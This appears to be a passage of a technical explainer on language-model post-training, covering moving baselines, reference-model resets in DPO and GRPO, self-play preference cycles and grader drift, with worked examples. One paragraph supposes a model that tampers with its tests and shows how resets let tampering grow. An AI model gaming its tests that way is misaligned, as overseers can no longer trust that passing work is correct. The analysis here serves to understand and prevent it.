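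Some developers distill without mixing in a reward. The Solar Open 2 team used distillation alone, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes switching off the graders during distillation from seven specialists. Ma and colleagues instead improved on their first student by repeating the process. They trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from that student, then distilled them back into it, which raised its score from 0.94 to 0.99 on their scale.

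Hübotter and colleagues tested the mixture in self-distillation, weighting GRPO's advantage at 90% and the self-teacher's at 10%. This helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which was unreliable at evaluating its own mistakes. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the mixture did slightly worse than self-distillation alone.

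## What happens when the baseline moves during training

When a model acts as its own teacher, its baseline changes with every update. Most other baselines move too. A group's mean reward rises as the policy improves, some trainers replace the reference model partway through, and a grader's criteria can change during training. These changes can affect the final policy or only the numbers in the training log.

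### An average that follows the policy

At the start of the three-answer example, the mean reward is 0.25 and answer B has an advantage of +0.25. If training changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the mean rises to 0.75 and B's advantage falls to −0.25, although B's reward is still 0.5 and its probability is still 0.3.

The objective is the same as before. The average change in B's preference, at a learning rate of 1, is

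π(B) · (R(B) − mean reward)

which is +0.075 at first and −0.075 later. Early in training, most of the probability that B gains comes from A, which is worse. Later, most of it comes from C, which is better. A constant baseline would give the same average changes.

When the baseline is the policy's own expected reward, the average advantage is zero for every policy, good or bad. It therefore can't show progress, so a trainer has to log the raw reward as well. For the same reason, the program must treat the baseline as a constant when it calculates the gradient. Otherwise it would be maximizing the expected reward minus itself, which is always zero.

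Estimates of the mean reward also lag behind its true value. If the mean reward rises steadily by r per response, a running average with step size η trails it by r/η. With a rise of 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, the gap is 0.1. While the policy improves, the baseline is therefore too low, which encourages committal behaviour. If the trainer then switches to harder problems, the baseline is too high for a while, which has the opposite effect.

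With fresh responses, this lag adds noise but doesn't change the average update. A lagging critic does more harm when λ is below 1, because its forecasts then replace part of the reward. Suppose the critic learned early on that the policy succeeds on 50% of attempts at a problem, but only 30% of those that open with an equation. The policy has since improved, and the true figures are now 60% and 80%. At λ = 0, the opening gets a weight of −0.2 instead of +0.2, so training discourages a good opening until the critic catches up. This is one reason to update the critic more often than the policy, as Hou and colleagues did.

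### What repeated resets add up to

With a KL penalty, the trainer can also move the reference model, by replacing it with a copy of the current policy and then continuing. Ackermann and colleagues work out what this does to the target distribution. If every round of training reaches its optimum, then

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(R / β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(R / β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2R / β)

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(kR / β)

where π₀ is the original model. The last line is the target of a single run with a penalty of β/k. So k rounds, which take k − 1 resets, have the same optimum as one run with a penalty k times weaker.

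The table shows five rounds of the three-answer example at β = 1. In each round, an answer gains probability if its reward is above the threshold, which is the soft value for that round.

| Round | Threshold | A | B | C | KL from that round's reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
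| 2 | 0.455 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 0.077 | 0.297 |
| 3 | 0.607 | 0.152 | 0.340 | 0.508 | 0.071 | 0.660 |
| 4 | 0.739 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 0.055 | 1.061 |
| 5 | 0.836 | 0.031 | 0.191 | 0.777 | 0.037 | 1.415 |

B scores 0.5 throughout. The first two rounds raise its probability, and the next three lower it by more than the first two raised it. A fixed reference model at β = 1 would have kept B's probability at 0.362 indefinitely. The KL divergence from the current reference never exceeds 0.08 and totals only 0.31 over the five rounds, although the policy has moved 1.415 from where it began.

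In the Bayesian reading of the penalty, each reset turns the posterior into a new prior, and training then counts the same evidence again. This happens when DPO reuses a fixed set of comparisons after a reset. With β = 0.1, a 60% majority for one answer multiplies the odds of that answer by about 58. If the original model favours the other answer by 1,000 to 1, the trained model still favours that answer by 17 to 1 after one round. After a second round on the same comparisons, it favours the majority's answer by 3.3 to 1.

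Resets also weaken the protection against rare exploits. In the earlier example of a model that tampers with its tests once in a million attempts, a penalty with β = 0.1 limited tampering to 0.04% of attempts. If the trainer resets the reference model between rounds, the target share of attempts that involve tampering rises to 14% after the second round and 98.5% after the third.

If the resets never stop, β/k approaches zero and the original model loses its influence, except that answers it gives zero probability stay impossible. Training then optimizes the unpenalized reward. This is the idea behind mirror descent, an optimization method in which each step maximizes the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the previous point. β still controls how far the policy moves in each round, but no longer determines where it ends up.

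Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, use this reading to choose between the two objectives. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve math problems using a Python interpreter. In each of three rounds, the model generated new solutions, and they used a version of DPO to train it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

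| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Three rounds, original reference model | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Three rounds, reference model updated each round | 83.9 | 51.2 |

Both preference-trained models in the table used a KL coefficient of 0.1. By the β/k rule, updating the reference model over three rounds resembles using a fixed reference with a coefficient of about 0.033. The paper reports no fixed-reference run with a coefficient that low, so some of the gain may come from a weaker penalty. When the reference was updated, a coefficient of 0.01 gave 81.7% on GSM8K and 0.5 gave 82.8%, so the size of each step still mattered.

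Training quickly made the solutions more alike, even as it raised the share that were correct from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. Drawing a third of the training solutions from the previous round's model raised the final MATH score from 49.5% to 51.2%. When the models had more than 16 attempts at each problem, preference training made little difference. Xiong and colleagues suggest that variety matters less in mathematics, where few lines of reasoning are correct, and that a stronger penalty protects skills outside the training domain.

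### Why trainers reset the reference model

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) introduced resets for DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, calling the method trust-region DPO (TR-DPO). They wanted to stop DPO from lowering the probability of preferred answers. As a pair's margin grows, the loss flattens and the pair has less influence on training, so a fall that has already begun is hard to reverse. A reset returns every margin to zero. For a pair with a margin of 4, this raises the weighting factor about 28-fold, from 0.018 to 0.5.

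They tested two kinds of update. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps. A soft update mixes the two models' parameters at every step:

θ_ref ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ_ref

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and θ_ref for the reference model's. With an α of 0.5, which was among the better values, a steadily moving policy is only about one step ahead of its reference model. Margins then stay close to zero, and almost nothing holds the policy near the original model.

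In a small artificial task, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences absent from the training data, and TR-DPO reduced this. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested language models, with GPT-4 as the judge. For a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts, updating the reference model improved win rates by 8.4% with DPO and 15% with KTO. For a Llama 3 model on Arena-Hard, the gains were 9.5 points with DPO and 2.3 with KTO. At the same KL divergence from the original model, the models trained with an updated reference also scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness.

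ProRL made resetting the reference model popular in reinforcement learning for a different reason. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the accumulated KL divergence from a fixed reference model comes to dominate the objective, and training stalls after a few hundred steps. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) took the same approach when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight consecutive runs, using about 16,000 GPU hours. They reset the reference model when test scores fell or stopped improving.

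Near the end of the first run, the model's score on competitive programming dropped sharply. After a reset of the reference model, a second run with the same settings kept improving. By the end of the last run, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's record of past gradients, and later runs added new data and a penalty for unfinished answers and used larger groups, so the experiment can't show how much the new reference model contributed.

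The explanation also fits the numbers poorly. In the survey's formula, the penalty adds

β · (π_ref / π − 1)

to each token's weight. For a token that the policy now favours more than the reference model does, this lies between −β and 0. *Scaling Up RL* used a β of 0.0001, while GRPO's advantages are typically around 1 in size. The penalty can match such an advantage only if the sampled token is about 10,000 times as likely under the reference model as under the policy. Such tokens are rare, though the high sampling temperature of 1.2 would have made them more common. Perhaps a few extreme tokens did dominate the penalty, or perhaps much of the benefit came from the fresh optimizer.

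### The same optimum, but a different result

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker penalty could replace resets. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model, which they treated as the truth, to label the training comparisons and judge the results. The summarizing models trained only on scores from a smaller reward model that had learned from those labels. The table shows the percentage of the time that the larger reward model scored a trained model's summary above the reference summary.

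| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

With GRPO, resets helped three of the four models a great deal. For Pythia 1B, no constant β worked as well as resetting. Lowering β to β/k in round k, as the formula suggests, worked better than a constant β but not as well as resetting.

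One comparison was between a run with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, and a run with β = 0.06 and no resets. Five 200-step rounds at 0.3 should have the same optimum as one run at 0.06. After 1,200 steps, or six rounds, the two runs got similar scores from the reward model used in training, but the run with resets scored much higher on the true reward.

The β/k rule applies to whole policies, so if both runs had reached the shared optimum, their true rewards would have been equal too. Their true rewards differed, so at least one run had not reached it. Many policies of different quality can get the same score from a flawed reward model, and which one training finds depends on the path it takes.

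Ackermann and colleagues attribute the effect to the later part of each round. After the reference model is reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient becomes large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the policy settles in a region where small changes to its parameters make little difference to the reward. The training reward model was also more accurate on the responses the policy produced there. The next round starts from this region, and the new reference model keeps the policy near it, which a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model would not do.

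Resetting the baseline too often could be wasteful. Longer rounds gave better results, but rounds of 400 steps took too much computation, so the chosen length was 200.

The KL estimate may also explain part of the gap, since the β/k rule assumes the true penalty. Ackermann and colleagues put the estimate in the loss. If the estimate used there is k3, the penalty has the gradient of the swapped divergence, and resets no longer add up in the same way. In the three-answer example, two rounds at β = 1 would then leave C with a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.48 after a single run at β = 0.5.

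The advantage of resets mostly disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. The win rate with resets was 17.4%, against 16.9% with a fixed penalty, for the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 27.1% against 27.6% for the one with 1.5 billion, and 49.2% against 52.8% for the one with 3 billion. When the researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with two other starting models and reward models, resets did worse in one case (22.3% against 25.1%) and better in the other (42.4% against 38.5%). They stopped these runs early, based on the training win rate, and stopping early may have cut short the phase in which resets are supposed to help.

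TR-DPO's results are also inconsistent. Gorbatovski and colleagues reported clear gains on Reddit summaries, but Ackermann and colleagues found that TR-DPO changed DPO's win rate on the same task by less than two points in either direction. The two studies used different judges and models. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that resets do little for DPO because it has no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit.

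### When the reference model degenerates

A reset is useful only if the new reference model is still good. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied TR-DPO's hard updates to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. When they updated the reference model every 32 steps, the trained model lost its ability to produce plausible images. They suggest that the damage compounded because, as the reference model got worse, staying close to it no longer kept the trained model from getting worse too.

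To fix this, they measure how far the reference model has moved from the original. They estimate this from how well the two models remove noise from a small sample of preferred images. Once the divergence passes a threshold, they freeze the reference model for the rest of training. The policy can still move, but only relative to a model that is known to work. In the three-answer example, a threshold of 0.25 would freeze the reference model after the second round, and the policy would then stay at the third round's probabilities instead of continuing towards C.

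The table shows how often the images beat those of the original model, averaged over five automatic scorers.

| Training | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO, fixed reference model | 69.4 |
| DPO, KL coefficient cut to a fifth | 69.5 |
| DPO, reference model returned to the original at the threshold | 69.6 |
| DPO, reference model frozen at the threshold | 76.8 |

As in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, weakening the penalty did not work as well as moving the reference model. Returning the reference model to the original whenever it passed the threshold was safe but undid most of the benefit. The freezing rule also made results much less sensitive to how often the reference model was updated. In the Humanline experiments on mathematics, language models' results were similarly sensitive to update frequency.

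### Opponents that improve

Some methods score a response by how often it beats another model's responses. In self-play, the other model is the current policy or a recent copy of it. The policy's average win rate against itself is always 50%, so, like the average advantage, it can't show progress.

Suppose raters in the three-answer example choose between answers according to differences in reward. Against the starting policy, B wins 56% of the time. Once the policy's probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, B wins only 44% of the time. B's advantage changes sign, as it did with the mean reward, and the change is again harmless because C has the highest win rate against both policies.

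That changes if preferences form a cycle. Suppose a model can give a short, a detailed or a friendly answer, and three equal-sized groups of raters rank these answers as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Detailed | Friendly |
| 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Short |
| 3 | Friendly | Short | Detailed |

Raters prefer the short answer to the detailed one in two-thirds of comparisons, the detailed answer to the friendly one in two-thirds, and the friendly answer to the short one in two-thirds. Each rater is consistent, but no set of reward scores can reproduce all three majorities, so which answer is best depends on the answer it is compared with.

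Suppose that in each round, the policy maximizes its win rate against its previous version, minus a penalty for moving away from that version. If β = 1/6 and the policy initially gives short answers 50% of the time, it goes round the cycle.

| Round | Short | Detailed | Friendly | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 51.7% |
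| 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 46.5% |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 51.2% |

Each version beats the one before it, but the tenth loses to the initial policy. By round 15, short answers lead again, by a wider margin than at the start.

The swings grow because each round moves the policy further from the balanced mix of one-third each. If w(y) is answer y's win rate against the current policy, the KL divergence of the balanced mix from the policy changes in each round by

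log Σ π(y) · exp(w(y) / β) − 1 / (2β)

The win rates average one half under the policy and the exponential curve bends upwards, so the first term is larger than 1/(2β) unless all the win rates are equal.

Keeping the original reference model stops the cycling. With the same β, the policy still competes against its previous version, but it settles within a few rounds at about 50% short, 24% detailed and 26% friendly answers. The cycling returns if the penalty is weak enough. At a third of that β, a stable point exists at roughly 41% short, 25% detailed and 34% friendly answers, but the same procedure never settles there.

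Nash learning aims directly for such stable points. A Nash equilibrium here is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which in the unpenalized example is the balanced mix. Older results on self-play guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches an equilibrium, and keeping every past version of a language model is impractical. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the original reference model. They proved that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium of the penalized game, and that its KL divergence from that equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. The proof assumes exact preference probabilities and exact updates, which language-model training doesn't have.

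Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that these methods need new samples from the policy, so a developer with only a fixed dataset can't use them directly. An equilibrium may also be a poor answer to the original problem, because a model that picks a style at random gives many users a style they dislike. If the model could tell which group a user belongs to, each group would have its own consistent ranking and the cycle would disappear.

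### Graders whose criteria shift

People who grade outputs can change their minds about what they are looking for. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine practitioners who graded language-model outputs with the help of an evaluation tool. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading showed them what their criteria should be. They thought of some criteria only after seeing a particular kind of output, and some practitioners wanted to change earlier grades.

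Drift in a grader affects some baselines more than others. If a grader becomes stricter and takes 0.2 off every score, a group mean also falls by 0.2, so each answer's weight in the update stays the same. A comparison between two new answers doesn't change either. But with a pass mark of 0.5, an answer that used to score 0.6 now fails. In KTO, this could turn a good label into a bad one and reverse that answer's update. A running average with a step of 0.01 needs about 69 responses to absorb half of the change, and in the meantime it makes ordinary answers look worse than they are.

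No baseline can correct for a grader who starts to rank answers differently. If a grader comes to value brevity and now scores answer B above answer C, the best policy has changed, and training with a group-mean baseline will push the policy towards B. This may be an improvement, since later criteria often reflect a better understanding of the task. But a dataset collected over several weeks may then contain labels for two different objectives, with no record of which labels belong to which.

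Developers sometimes change the grader on purpose. Ackermann and colleagues note that retraining the reward model on responses from the current policy can keep it accurate, though the new labels are expensive. The retrained model may also have a different zero point, which would immediately outdate any critic or per-prompt record based on the old scores.

### How to detect drift

The simplest test for a changing grader is to keep a fixed set of old outputs and score it again from time to time. The outputs are the same, so any change comes from the grader or from chance. Suppose the set has 400 outputs and 10% of pass/fail grades flip at random between sessions. The overall pass rate would then typically change by about 1.6 percentage points by chance, so a change of 5 points would be strong evidence of drift. The trainer should also check whether the same outputs still pass, because the grader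 can change which outputs it passes without changing the overall pass rate.

When the opponent changes during training, the trainer can keep a frozen copy of the starting policy and measure win rates against it. This would have shown that the tenth policy in the cycle lost to the starting policy, even though it beat its predecessor. A single frozen opponent stops being informative once the policy beats it almost every time, so it helps to keep several versions from different stages of training.

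When the reference model moves, the useful measure is the KL divergence from the original model. Ackermann and colleagues plotted quality against this divergence, as did Gorbatovski and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues used an estimate of it to decide when to freeze the reference model. Measuring it requires keeping the original model and occasionally running it on a sample of responses, which takes far less compute than a penalty that needs the original model at every step.

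A large divergence doesn't show whether the policy has improved. Ackermann and colleagues could tell only because they used a separate, fixed judge that took no direct part in the updates. Outside a controlled experiment, people can judge by comparing old and new responses without knowing which is which. It's best to do this in a single session, so their criteria have less time to shift.
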